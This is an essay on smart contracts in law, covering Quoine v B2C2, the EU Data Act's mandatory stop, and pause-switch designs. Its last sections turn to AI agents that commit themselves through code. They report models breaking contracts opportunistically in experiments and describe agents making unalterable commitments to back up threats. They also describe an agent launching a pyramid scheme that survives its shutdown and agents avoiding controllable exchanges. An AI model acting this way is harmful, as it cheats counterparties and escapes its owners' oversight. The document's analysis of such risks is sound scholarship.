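On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but did not update the program that placed its own orders, so the program stopped offering to exchange ether for bitcoin. Quoine got no warning because the relevant alert was switched off. Other traders gradually used up the remaining orders.

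By the night of 19 April there were so few orders on the exchange that its software wrongly classed two customers who had borrowed ether as at risk of not repaying. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was set by B2C2, an English trading firm. B2C2's program normally based its prices on other traders' orders, but when there were too few, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the usual rate of 0.04.

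B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth around 12 bitcoin, for about 3,092 bitcoin on Quoine's exchange. One customer, Pulsar, had only 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the exchange's software did not check the balance. At 6.15 the next morning B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades the same day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's terms described a completed trade as "irreversible". A month before the trades, Quoine had also posted a statement on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges held that this statement was not part of the contract because Quoine had not given its users proper notice of it. The Singapore International Commercial Court ruled in March 2019 that cancelling the trades was a breach of contract. In February 2020 the Court of Appeal upheld that ruling by four votes to one.

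### What the programmer knew

The judges disagreed about whether the trades were void because of a mistake. Courts will not usually hold people to a price they named by mistake if the other side knew about the mistake. In an earlier Singapore case, an online shop accidentally offered printers for S$66 instead of S$3,854. One buyer realised the price was wrong, told his friends, and ordered in bulk. The Court of Appeal did not let the buyers enforce the sales.

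In Quoine's case, no human knew about the trades until they had happened. Four of the five judges therefore considered what B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, who was also one of its directors, had known. His program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so its prices reflected choices he had made earlier. The judges asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. They considered his knowledge up to the time of the trades, so the test would also have covered a mistake he discovered after writing the program if he had then left it running.

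Boonen passed this test. He had included the fallback price mainly to keep the program working and to protect B2C2 in very unusual markets, and had already reduced it from 50 bitcoin to 10. The trial judge thought his choice opportunistic but not sinister. The majority on appeal also thought that Quoine's customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, but had not been mistaken about a term of the contract.

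Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. B2C2's own email showed what such a trader would have thought. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not agree to accept every malfunction. He would have let Quoine cancel the trades, although he thought courts should protect any innocent third party who had since bought the bitcoin.

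The majority's test leaves little room for relief, because a programmer can seldom foresee a particular malfunction. It may even reward programmers for not thinking about how an extreme price might be accepted. Mance's test is closer to the purpose of the law of mistake, which is to stop people from keeping a benefit they know the other side never meant to give them.

But reversing a trade can do harm. B2C2's software immediately began selling the bitcoin, and had sold nearly a third of it on nine other exchanges before Quoine cancelled the trades. Quoine could also have prevented the episode cheaply, which is a good reason to make it bear the loss under Posner and Rosenfield's test for unexpected events. That reason would not apply if an outsider had cut a cable, one of Mance's examples. His test therefore seems the better general rule, even though Quoine did not especially deserve to benefit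 from it.

### Why B2C2 could not have the bitcoin

B2C2 won, but the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) did not order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin. B2C2 had argued that bitcoin's price moved too much for a court to calculate damages reliably. The judge replied that courts were used to valuing volatile assets. Bitcoin's price had risen sharply since April 2017, so specific performance would have made Quoine buy it at the new price. The judge thought this would cause substantial hardship, particularly as B2C2 was a market maker and not a long-term investor. He awarded damages, with the amount to be decided later.

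According to A&O Shearman, an English county court gave a similar reason for refusing to order a borrower to return 115.69 ether. The borrower had failed to repay in 2019 and probably could not afford the ether at its later price.

These decisions show how much an automated transfer can change the outcome. Quoine's software delivered the bitcoin within moments, but two years later a judge refused to order the same delivery. If B2C2 had traded through a smart contract that nobody could alter, it would have kept the bitcoin and any increase in value, however much hardship this caused. In the Sheffield supermarket case, Lord Hoffmann weighed the cost of performance against the landlord's loss, but a smart contract makes that comparison only if its programmers have included it.

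### Who answers for a program

The Singapore test relies on a link between what the programmer decided and what the program did. The trial judge expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence, where a computer might be said to "have a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines this problem for systems that operate without human involvement and can respond differently to the same input. The programmer of such a system may have no idea what price it will offer.

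Lawmakers have mostly held the user of an automated system responsible for the contracts it makes. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, recognises contracts between two programs even if no person knew about them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot on its website was itself responsible for giving a customer wrong advice about a refund, and made the airline compensate the customer.

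UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in the same year. Under it, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not, each action counts as that of the person who used the system for that purpose. A contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. The Model Law has legal force only in countries that adopt it as legislation.

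Under another article of the Model Law, one that countries can leave out, a party cannot rely on what the other party's system did if the other party could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew or should have known this. This rule is closer to Mance's dissent than to the majority's test. Quoine's customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price, and B2C2 recognised a breakdown as soon as it saw the trades. But it only saw them the next morning, and a court would have to decide whether that was soon enough.

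The article also suits unpredictable systems better, because a court can ask what the users expected without having to work out what a programmer was thinking. This would matter more for AI agents that choose their own commitments, since the person bound by a deal may not know it exists.

### Getting the money back

In 2017 several scholars argued that smart contracts remove flexibility that people need. Kevin Werbach and Nicolas Cornell pointed out that contract law mainly settles complaints after something has gone wrong. A program that guarantees performance does not do this, so they expected people to still go to court, but to undo transfers rather than to obtain them.

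Jeremy Sklaroff was more concerned with the cost of writing the code. A company can promise "reasonable efforts" and work out the details if a problem arises, whereas a programmer has to specify in advance exactly what counts as performance. Companies also overlook minor breaches when circumstances change, which is cheaper than rewriting the contract. The sociologist Karen Levy noted that people leave terms vague, or include terms they do not intend to enforce, to keep a relationship going. A landlord might put a late fee in the lease but never charge it to a reliable tenant, while a program would charge it the first time the rent was late.

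Defenders of smart contracts can reply that courts can still undo the result by ordering people to give money back. Suppose the machine seller locks the earlier penalty of 500 in a program, which pays it all to the buyer when the machine does not arrive. An English court would have limited the buyer to its loss of 50, so the seller could sue for the other 450. Once the buyer repaid the 450, both would be where they would have been if the court had refused to enforce the penalty.

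This reply is correct in principle, but the seller now has to sue to get the money back. If a lawsuit costs 100 and the seller has a one in five chance of recovering the 450, it would get back 90 on average, so it will not sue, and the buyer will keep a penalty that no English court would have awarded.

Recovery can be doubtful even when both parties are known and solvent. While Quoine's appeal was pending, B2C2 asked for part of its damages in advance. It had reserves of about S$15 million and promised to repay the money if it lost the appeal. In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the Singapore International Commercial Court found this promise insufficient protection because B2C2 had no assets in Singapore and traded in a volatile market. The judge ordered Quoine to pay US$4 million into court, to be held until the dispute was settled. A smart contract could hold disputed money in the same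 way, but one that pays immediately would not provide this protection.

The problem is much worse when nobody knows who received the money. Courts can sometimes still act if an identifiable company controls the assets. In December 2019 the High Court in London froze 96 bitcoin from a ransomware payment without knowing who the criminals were. Investigators had traced the bitcoin to an exchange, which could obey the order. In 2023 the same court ordered Oasis, a company that ran software for managing smart contracts, to recover cryptocurrency taken in a theft of more than $300 million the year before. Oasis could do so because it could still change its program.

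Neither order would have worked against The DAO's attacker if the ether had left the child DAO for an anonymous account that no company controlled. A judge could have declared the transfer void, but nobody could have reversed it without another fork. Courts therefore need someone who can stop or change a program, and Article 36 of the EU's 2023 Data Act requires a built-in way to stop one. The seller who has lost 450 too much needs either a program that can be stopped or changed, or a buyer who can be found and has the money to repay.

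## Article 36 of the EU Data Act: a legal duty to build a stop into smart contracts

Article 36 of the EU Data Act (Regulation 2023/2854), which has applied since 12 September 2025, requires smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements to include a way to stop them. Suppose a tractor manufacturer agrees to give an insurer the data its machines record in return for a monthly fee. A smart contract could send the data automatically whenever the fee arrives. If the manufacturer later ended the agreement but nobody could stop the program, the insurer could keep paying and receiving data, and the manufacturer could not take back any data the insurer had already copied.

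The article, which EUR-Lex publishes in full, sets five requirements:

- The program must be robust enough to avoid errors and withstand manipulation by outsiders.
- It must have a mechanism for ending further transactions, and internal functions that can reset, stop or interrupt it, particularly to avoid "future accidental executions".
- After a shutdown, it must be possible to archive the code and the record of past transactions.
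- Strict controls must limit who has access to the program.
- The program must be consistent with the agreement it carries out.

The duty falls on the vendor of an application that uses such a program. If there is no vendor, it falls on anyone who deploys the program for others as part of their business. Whoever bears the duty must assess whether the program complies and issue a formal declaration that it does. Each member state sets its own penalties. Recital 104 (reprinted in DATUREX, 2023), an explanatory note to the regulation, exempts companies that write a smart contract only for internal use.

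The recital also states that the power to stop a program "implies mutual consent by the parties". The article does not specify who may use the stop. If both sides have to agree, the stop adds nothing to their ordinary freedom to cancel a contract together, and it is useless against someone who profits from a malfunction. B2C2, for example, would have been unlikely to agree to interrupt its sales at 250 times the market price. Stopping a program also does not reverse payments it has already made, so Article 36 would not help the machine seller who lost 450 too much, even if it covered sales of goods, which it does not.

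### A rule that may not last

Before the article became law, blockchain companies objected that its wording could reach far beyond data sharing and make most smart contracts unlawful. According to CoinDesk's *EU's Data Act Final Draft Still Contains Controversial Smart Contract Kill Switch* (2023), lawmakers largely ignored pleas from organisations linked to the Polygon, NEAR and Cardano blockchains.

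In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would also expressly allow penalties for ending cloud contracts early. The Commission argued that there were no agreed technical standards or clear definitions of terms such as "robustness", and that a compulsory stop was potentially incompatible with public blockchains "built on immutable ledgers". A policy paper by the Frankfurt School (2026), a German business school, supported deletion and called the provision impracticable.

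The Commission's point about definitions is fair, since vendors have to certify that their programs meet requirements nobody has defined. Its point about ledgers is weaker. A blockchain like Ethereum keeps a permanent record of what has happened, but a program on it can still include a stop if its designers build one in at the start, as many do. The requirement conflicts only with programs that their designers want nobody to control.

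Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, opposed the deletion in June 2026. His *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026) argues that removing the article would leave a gap in the regulation of automated data sharing. He accepts that legislators should deal with the legal uncertainty, but wants to keep minimum standards for security and control. The draft only advises the two committees leading on the package.

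The Council, which represents the member states, took the package off its June agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, as AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* reports. On 21 October ambassadors agreed the Council's position, a 179-page text, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*.

Smart contracts do not seem to have caused the delay. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft, lists trade secrets, cookie consent and cyber incident reporting as the main matters ambassadors had discussed that month. The headline of the Council's October announcement, *Digital rulebook* (2026), mentions only data protection, privacy and cyber reporting. This suggests that few governments felt strongly about Article 36, but it does not show whether the October text keeps or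 deletes the article.

Negotiations cannot start until Parliament has its own position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects it to have one in February 2027, so the package will miss the end-of-2026 deadline that EU leaders set in March. Article 36 remains law in the meantime.

### How to build a stop

The simplest stop is a pause function. The program checks a switch before it does anything else:

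```
pay_seller():
    if the switch is set to "paused": do nothing
    otherwise, if the carrier has reported delivery: send 100 to the seller
```

Whoever holds the key to the switch can block correct payments as well as mistaken ones. A buyer with the key could take delivery of the machine, pause the program, and offer to restart it if the seller agrees to return 40 of the 100. The program was meant to prevent this hold-up. A seller with the key could fail to deliver and block the buyer's refund. A pause also does not settle who should get the money, so the program needs a way to decide that afterwards.

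Replaceable code gives whoever controls it much more power. Developers usually cannot edit a program once it is on a blockchain, but they can divide it into two parts. The first holds the money and looks up its rules in the second. An administrator can then change the rules by linking the first part to a replacement for the second. This lets a company repair a fault like The DAO's, or obey a court order, as Oasis did in 2023. It also lets the administrator rewrite any term or take all the money, and a thief who gains control of the administrator's key can do the same. In February 2025 hackers tricked staff at the exchange Bybit into approving what looked like a routine transfer but replaced the code that controlled the exchange's wallet. The hackers then stole about $1.5 billion in ether.

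Sharing the keys makes such abuse harder. A program might require signatures from three of five key holders. Suppose thieves have a 5% chance of stealing any one key in a given year, and the risks are independent. The chance that they get at least three is about 0.1%. If one company keeps three of the keys in the same place, the risk rises to about 5%. Ronin, a network built for an online game, required five signatures out of nine, but one company held four of the keys and had access to a fifth. Hackers broke into that company's systems in March 2022 and took about $600 million. Key holders can also conspire, or refuse to sign when somebody needs their help.

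A time delay limits those who have the power to release a party, but doesn't give anyone that power. If an administrator has to announce a change a week before it takes effect, customers who dislike it can withdraw their money first. This protects only people who are free to withdraw, so it doesn't help a buyer with 100 locked in the program. Delays also slow down repairs. In September 2021 a faulty update made Compound, a lending program, give some users tens of millions of dollars too much. Its rules required about a week to approve and carry out any change, so users could keep claiming the money in the meantime. Designers therefore often allow an immediate pause but delay any change to the rules.

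The last method is to let an outside arbitrator decide. The buyer, the seller and the arbitrator each hold a key, and any two of them can move the money. If the buyer and seller agree, they do not need the arbitrator. If they disagree, the arbitrator sides with one of them or proposes a division. Unlike a simple pause, this arrangement lets the arbitrator apply a legal standard. An arbitrator who followed English law could give the buyer 50 of the locked 500 penalty and return 450 to the seller, who would not have to sue.

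The arbitrator might still conspire with one side or make a mistake, and once the program has paid, an appeal may come too late. Kleros, an online arbitration service, tries to make bribery harder by drawing its jurors at random from people who have put down a deposit. Jurors who vote with the majority earn a fee, and the rest lose part of their deposit. The design is based on Schelling's idea that people who cannot communicate tend to settle on the most obvious answer, which Kleros hopes will be the correct one. But a juror who expects the others to get a case wrong earns more by voting with them.

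### Tornado Cash

Some developers deliberately leave out every kind of stop. Tornado Cash is a group of programs on Ethereum that hide where money came from. Users pay a fixed amount, such as one ether, into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new account, so outsiders cannot easily connect the withdrawal to the deposit. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up their power to change the pools, through a procedure that involved more than a thousand volunteers.

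The pools attracted people who wanted privacy, but also criminals. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said North Korean hackers had laundered more than $455 million through it. Six users sued, including one who had used it to donate to Ukraine anonymously.

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled in their favour. The sanctions statute let the Treasury block property in which a foreign person had an interest. Judge Don Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that nobody owned these programs because nobody could change them or stop others from using them. The Treasury argued that the programs were contracts, or at least services, and that both counted as property. The court answered that the programs were not contracts,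 because a contract needs two parties and these had nobody on the other side. It also held that they were tools rather than services. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

The decision covered only the programs that nobody could change, and it interpreted only one group of sanctions laws. People who write such software can still be prosecuted, and a Dutch court convicted one of Tornado Cash's developers of money laundering in May 2024. But punishing a developer does not stop the program, which also kept running throughout the sanctions. If thieves pay stolen money into a pool, no court can order anyone to send it back.

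The ruling also gives developers a reason to give up control. A company that keeps a key can expect court orders to use it, while a program without one may be out of reach of some sanctions. Article 36 instead requires vendors to keep some means of control, whether or not they want the responsibility.

### Who should hold the switch?

A commitment that someone can switch off is only as credible as that person. This is the main objection to any stop, and it makes some arrangements pointless. If a seller can stop the program that guarantees its own promise, the buyer has little more than the promise. But the objection doesn't apply if only the person who benefits from a commitment can cancel it, as with any ordinary promise. A stop that requires both parties' consent also prevents either of them from escaping alone. It is inadequate only for people who want to rule out changes they would later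 both agree to, like the business owner and manager who want to keep a profit share in place until the results are in.

If an outsider controls the stop, whether it helps the seller depends on how often the outsider misuses it. Suppose the seller spends 80 on building the machine and the program should pay it 100, but in three deals out of a hundred a fault sends the money to a stranger. The seller then gains 17 on average. An outsider with a stop could prevent two of those three losses. If the outsider also wrongly blocked the seller's payment in one deal out of a hundred, the seller's average gain would rise to 18. If the outsider did so in five deals, the gain would fall to 14. The seller is better off with the stop as long as the outsider wrongly blocks payment in less than 2% of deals.

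Ordinary contracts also depend on outsiders, because enforcing them requires reliable courts. Judges give reasons and should have no stake in the result, and the losing side can often appeal. A key holder chosen by one party may offer none of these protections. An independent arbitrator with a short delay before payment comes closest to providing them, but this costs more than a pause button and loses some of the speed that makes smart contracts attractive.

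There is still a reasonable case for programs that nobody can stop. Criminals can threaten a person who holds a key that can stop a program, and governments can give that person orders. As in Schelling's argument about the secret ballot, nobody can force developers to use a power they don't have. This protection may matter much more than software faults to someone sending money to a banned opposition party, but probably not to a company that shares tractor data.

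This difference favours deleting Article 36, which would let people choose whether to include a stop. The best reason to keep the requirement is that a vendor's customers may not be able to read the code, and so may not notice that a stop is missing. But the current text would apparently let the vendor alone control the stop and interrupt its customers' agreements whenever that suited it. A rule would protect customers better if it reserved the stop for both parties acting together or for someone independent of them.

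## AI agents that bind themselves by code

Being able to stop a program helps only if somebody notices in time that it has gone wrong. That is less likely when both sides of a deal are AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a person or company with little supervision. Two agents could negotiate a supply contract, lock up the money and complete the deal overnight, before either owner had seen it. They could also make a kind of promise that people cannot, because an agent can let the other side read its code before either acts.

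### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, worked out what such promises could achieve. His example has two programmers who each decide whether to let others use their disk space. Both do better if both share than if neither does, but each does best by keeping their own space and using the other's. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a game in which self-interest leaves both players worse off. With illustrative numbers, a programmer earns:

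| | Other shares | Other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer shares | 3 | 0 |
| Programmer refuses | 4 | 1 |

Refusing earns 1 more than sharing whatever the other does, so both refuse and earn 1 each when they could have had 3.

Tennenholtz changed the game by having each player submit a program that makes the choice and can first read the other player's program. Both can submit this one:

```
if the other program is identical to this one: share
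otherwise: refuse
```

When the two programs match, both players share and earn 3. If one player submits a different program, the texts no longer match, so the other program does not share and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so the pair is what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

The promise is safe to make because it commits a player to share only with someone who has made the same promise. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes legal contracts in a similar way, with each side committing to honour the contract if the other does. But a contract needs a court to deal with a breach, while the program checks the other side before it acts. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) points out that smart contracts on Ethereum can also inspect one another.

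Tennenholtz proved that the method extends well beyond this game, letting players reach any outcome that gives each of them at least as much as they could secure if all the others tried to minimize their payoff. Everyone submits the same program, which does its part if all the programs match and otherwise punishes whoever submitted a different one. People who deal with each other repeatedly can reach similar outcomes by punishing a cheat in later rounds, but the programs need only one round.

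The method does not guarantee cooperation. Two programs that always refuse are also in equilibrium, because neither player gains by sharing alone. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) confirms that bad outcomes of the original game remain equilibria. The test for identical text is also fragile, since two programs that differ by a single space would refuse each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a more tolerant design, a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, after about 20 steps on average. The earlier simulations then copy that choice, so both programs cooperate.

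### Two demands for 70

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can see that they do better if both share than if both refuse. Bargaining is harder because the players want different outcomes. Suppose two agents must divide 100. Each names a demand, and if the demands add up to more than 100, both get nothing.

Schelling advised negotiators to make it impossible for themselves to give way. When two AI agents are dividing 100, one can follow this advice by publishing unalterable code that demands 70, which leaves the other a choice between 30 and nothing. But if both do this at the same moment, their demands total 140 and both get nothing, even though each would now accept 30 if it could change its code.

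If two agents that both wait will split the money equally, an agent earns:

| | Other commits to 70 | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent commits to 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Agent waits | 30 | 50 |

An agent does better to commit if the other will wait, and to wait if the other will commit. When neither can tell what the other will do, the game has an equilibrium in which each commits 40% of the time. Committing then earns an average of 42 (60% of 70), and so does waiting (60% of 50, plus 40% of 30). Both agents commit in 16% of cases and get nothing, which lowers their average from 50 to 42.

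Agents that can read each other's code can still fail to agree on a division. By Tennenholtz's theorem, every division of the 100 is a program equilibrium, because a program can punish a deviation by demanding everything. If one agent's program insists on 70 for itself and the other's insists on an equal split, each will treat the other as deviating and demand everything, so both will get nothing.

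If one agent has committed to demanding 70 out of 100, an agent that can read that commitment before making its own will settle for 30, so whoever commits first wins. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, called this the commitment races problem in 2019. An agent that takes time to find out what the other side needs may discover that the other side has already committed, so it has an incentive to commit before it knows enough to choose a sensible demand. It could instead commit to refusing anything below 50, whatever it reads, but then it will reach no deal with an agent that has already committed to demanding 70.

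The worry depends on commitments being quick, visible and irrevocable. Human negotiators rarely meet all three conditions, since they can usually back down with some embarrassment. Agents that deal through programs no one can change could come much closer.

### Paying each other to cooperate

Agents can also promise payments that depend on what each of them does. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) tested such contracts on agents that learned by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. One agent proposed a contract, and any other could veto it. If none did, the contract moved reward between them automatically. No agent could break the contract, because it left them free to take any action and changed only what they earned.

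Their simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. Under the contract, a defector pays the other player 1.5. A player facing a cooperator now loses 1.5 by defecting but only 1 by cooperating. A player facing a defector loses 2 by defecting but only 1.5 by cooperating. Each player therefore does best by cooperating whatever the other does, and both have reason to accept the contract.

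The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents. In the game Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only while a nearby river is clean, but cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others. A contract lets the apple eaters pay other agents for each piece of rubbish they remove. In a traffic game, an ambulance can pay the slow cars ahead to let it through.

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached full cooperation in groups of every size, while agents that had no contracts or could only give each other gifts did not. The harder games needed a training method in which agents practised under randomly chosen contracts before learning which ones to propose and accept. Agents trained this way did at least as well as a single controller trained to run all of them, except in an apple-picking game with two agents, who had so much space that they hardly needed a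 contract.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that rational agents will always reach the best total outcome if the range of possible contracts is wide enough. That range includes payments as large as the most an agent could earn over its lifetime. If an agent earns at most 1 per step and values each step 1% less than the one before, its lifetime earnings are worth at most 100, and it could owe all of that for one wrong move. An English court would ask whether such a sum was out of all proportion to the other side's interest in performance, but nobody reviews the agents' contracts.

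A huge penalty is often unnecessary, and it is harmless only if agents never make mistakes and so never pay it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, any payment over 1 is enough to secure cooperation, and raising it to 100 only increases what an agent owes after a mistake. The experiments capped payments, but some caps were loose. In the apple-picking game, an agent that took an apple worth 1 from a depleted area could owe as much as 10.

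Under the theorem, the proposer also gets the whole gain from the contract, because the others will accept anything that leaves them no worse off. The best total outcome is no longer guaranteed if several agents can make proposals. Christoffersen and colleagues suggested that designers could make contracts fairer by limiting the payments, though this might reduce the total.

### When language models sign contracts

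More recent experiments use language models, which can negotiate in ordinary English. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games in which self-interest works against the group. In single games with no extra rules, all six consistently made the uncooperative choice. The study then compared four mechanisms, namely repeated play, reputations, contracts, and a mediator that chooses for every player who delegates to it. Contracts and mediation worked best. Repeated play helped much less when the models kept changing partners.

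*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares contracts that code enforces with contracts that an AI judge interprets. Two copies of the same model cross a small board of red and blue squares, and each move uses up a chip of the matching colour. One player has red chips and the other has blue, and each also has two green chips for the start and finish. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and every leftover chip earns 5. Without a contract, the players can promise to use their own chips for each other's moves, but they can also break those promises.

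On boards where each player needed the other's help, both players reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract. Both reached it in 79% of games when they turned their agreement into code that moved the chips automatically, but in only 46% when an AI judge read the negotiation and decided which moves the agreement covered.

The judge was highly accurate, so its mistakes do not explain the poor result. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, and neither was usually enough to get both players home. Players with a judged contract proposed fewer than half as many further trades as players with a coded one, so they seem to have relied on the contract too heavily. The six models were mostly small or already dated, and most played each board once, so newer agents might not make the same mistake.

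Under the coded contract, a player who had promised a chip but had none left when it was due scored zero for the whole game. A player on course for 70 points could lose them all for failing to deliver one chip worth 5, although the other player might lose much more than 5 points if that chip was the last one it needed. As in *Astley v Weldon*, the penalty was the same for a trivial breach and a serious one. It also applied whether or not the shortage was the player's fault.

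*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) studied contracts that nobody enforced. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol played caterers and customers who agreed on deliveries and payments over 11 weeks, while ingredient prices changed and food spoiled. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but when conditions were very uncertain, many of the contracts left one side worse off than it would have been with no deal.

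The researchers tested whether the models kept their promises by giving them ready-made contracts and partners that performed as long as the model did. The models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the last payment after receiving all the food. Richard Posner defended efficient breach but thought courts should punish that kind of opportunism. In another game, a Claude Opus 5 caterer stopped delivering when the remaining payments no longer covered its costs. This resembles the case of the seller whose costs rise, except that the customer received no damages, so nothing made the caterer take the customer's loss into account.

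The models had instructions to maximise their own gain. Adding either an instruction not to break the contract first or a statement that they would deal with the same partner again cut the breach rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. An owner can therefore make an agent much more reliable through its instructions, but the other side usually cannot see those instructions, which is a good reason to want automatic enforcement.

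### Stronger threats and permanent mistakes

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and co-authors, surveys the dangers of interacting AI agents and warns that the ability to make credible commitments can also make threats more credible.

In the earlier example of the machine contract, a seller whose costs had not risen was bluffing when it threatened not to deliver, because it would earn 20 by delivering for 100 and lose 10 by breaching. Now the seller's agent sets up an unalterable program that receives all payments to the seller and destroys 40 of any payment below 125. Delivering for 100 would now lose the seller 20, so it would rather breach and lose 10. The buyer, who expects to recover only 10 in court, pays 125. The program has made the threat credible without changing what the machine costs to build. A court could cancel the higher price on the ground that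 the seller had bound itself in order to extract it, but the buyer would have to sue.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) proposes commitments that AI agents cannot break. It provides for expiry and a refund, and acknowledges that such commitments can strengthen threats.

Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, are more concerned with transactions that nobody can reverse. A bank can often correct a payment to the wrong person, but an agent that sends cryptocurrency to the wrong address may lose it for good. In their main example, an agent told to increase its holdings launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, which can go on attracting victims after the agent is shut down. They also point out that guaranteed payment makes it easier for an agent to hire strangers, including criminals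 who would never have trusted its word.

Marino and Juels recommend spending limits, extra signatures, reversible transactions and human approval for unusual payments. They concede that cryptocurrency can sometimes be controlled. Exchanges that convert it into ordinary money can identify their customers, and the companies that issue some coins can freeze those coins. But an agent could learn to avoid such exchanges and coins, and most of the safeguards must be in place before it gets access to the money.

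### Can the owners still get out?

Most legal ways out of a contract require someone to consider questions that the contract leaves out. A judge may ask whether one side threatened the other, whether a penalty is excessive, or whether a war has made delivery impossible, but a program checks only the conditions in its code.

The owners can still sue each other to undo a payment, since most laws treat an automated system's deals as its user's own. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) draws on the law of agency, which has long dealt with people who act on behalf of others. He argues that the usual ways of controlling such people, including monitoring and enforcement, may work poorly for AI agents because their decisions are hard to interpret and they act at great speed and scale. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) adds that it may be difficult to hold a company founder liable for what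 a team of unsupervised agents does.

Small losses are hard to recover in court even when everyone knows who the agents' owners are. An agent that loses an unfair forfeit of 2 in each of 10,000 deals has cost its owner 20,000, but no single claim is worth a lawsuit. If the deals were with thousands of different agents, the owner could not easily combine the claims. The legal ways out of a contract are therefore most likely to remain usable in large deals between companies that can find each other, and least likely in small, fast deals between strangers.

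These limits might also matter less for agents. Courts fill gaps in contracts because people lack the time to plan for everything, and agents can write long contracts with little effort. But twenty events that may or may not happen can combine in more than a million ways, and an agent still has to think of the twenty. In the catering experiment, the models included no contingency clauses unless the researchers suggested it, and the clauses they then added did little to make the contracts easier to keep. Those models may have lacked practice more than ability, so better agents could improve on this. Even a thorough contract does not help someone who signed it under threat.

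Other ways out of a contract exist to protect people's freedom, and an AI agent may not need them. Kronman defended the right to quit because people outgrow their values, and Sutherland defended bankruptcy because a debtor needs a reason to go on working. Neither reason obviously applies to a program that has promised to process invoices for ten years, unless AI systems turn out to have interests of their own. But both still apply to the agent's owner. If an agent pledges a person's future wages, that person needs a discharge as much as Hunt did, and it should make no difference that software agreed to the loan.

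### Building valves into the code

Agents could instead go beyond a simple pause and write some of these protections into their commitments. An expiry date is the easiest to add. Suppose two agents are dividing 100, each day of delay reduces the total by 5, and one agent's commitment to demand 70 lapses after two days. The other agent can wait and then take half of the remaining 90. That 45 is better than accepting 30 now, so the commitment achieves nothing. It works only if it lasts more than eight days, when half of what is left falls below 30. Short expiry dates would therefore weaken aggressive demands, but also useful promises. A buyer who is building a foundation needs the seller's commitment to last until delivery.

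A cap on forfeits limits the damage from accidents and from clauses that an agent should never have accepted. In the prisoner's dilemma contract, a cap of 2 would allow the useful payment of 1.5 and rule out a ruinous one, while a cap below 1 would prevent the agents from cooperating. Whoever sets the cap has to know roughly how much is at stake, which is easier for one type of deal than for a whole marketplace.

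Release by mutual consent would let two agents that had both demanded 70 cancel their demands, but each would then have the same reason to commit again. Mutual release works better for an ordinary contract that no longer suits either side. It doesn't help the victim of a threat, because the party making the threat would also have to consent.

Owners could also check their agents' deals and reject bad ones before they take effect. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes markets in which agents trade with each other but stay separate from the real financial system, with human approval for transactions that affect the outside world. But waiting for approval removes much of the speed that makes agents useful, and someone who has to approve hundreds of deals a day will probably stop reading them.

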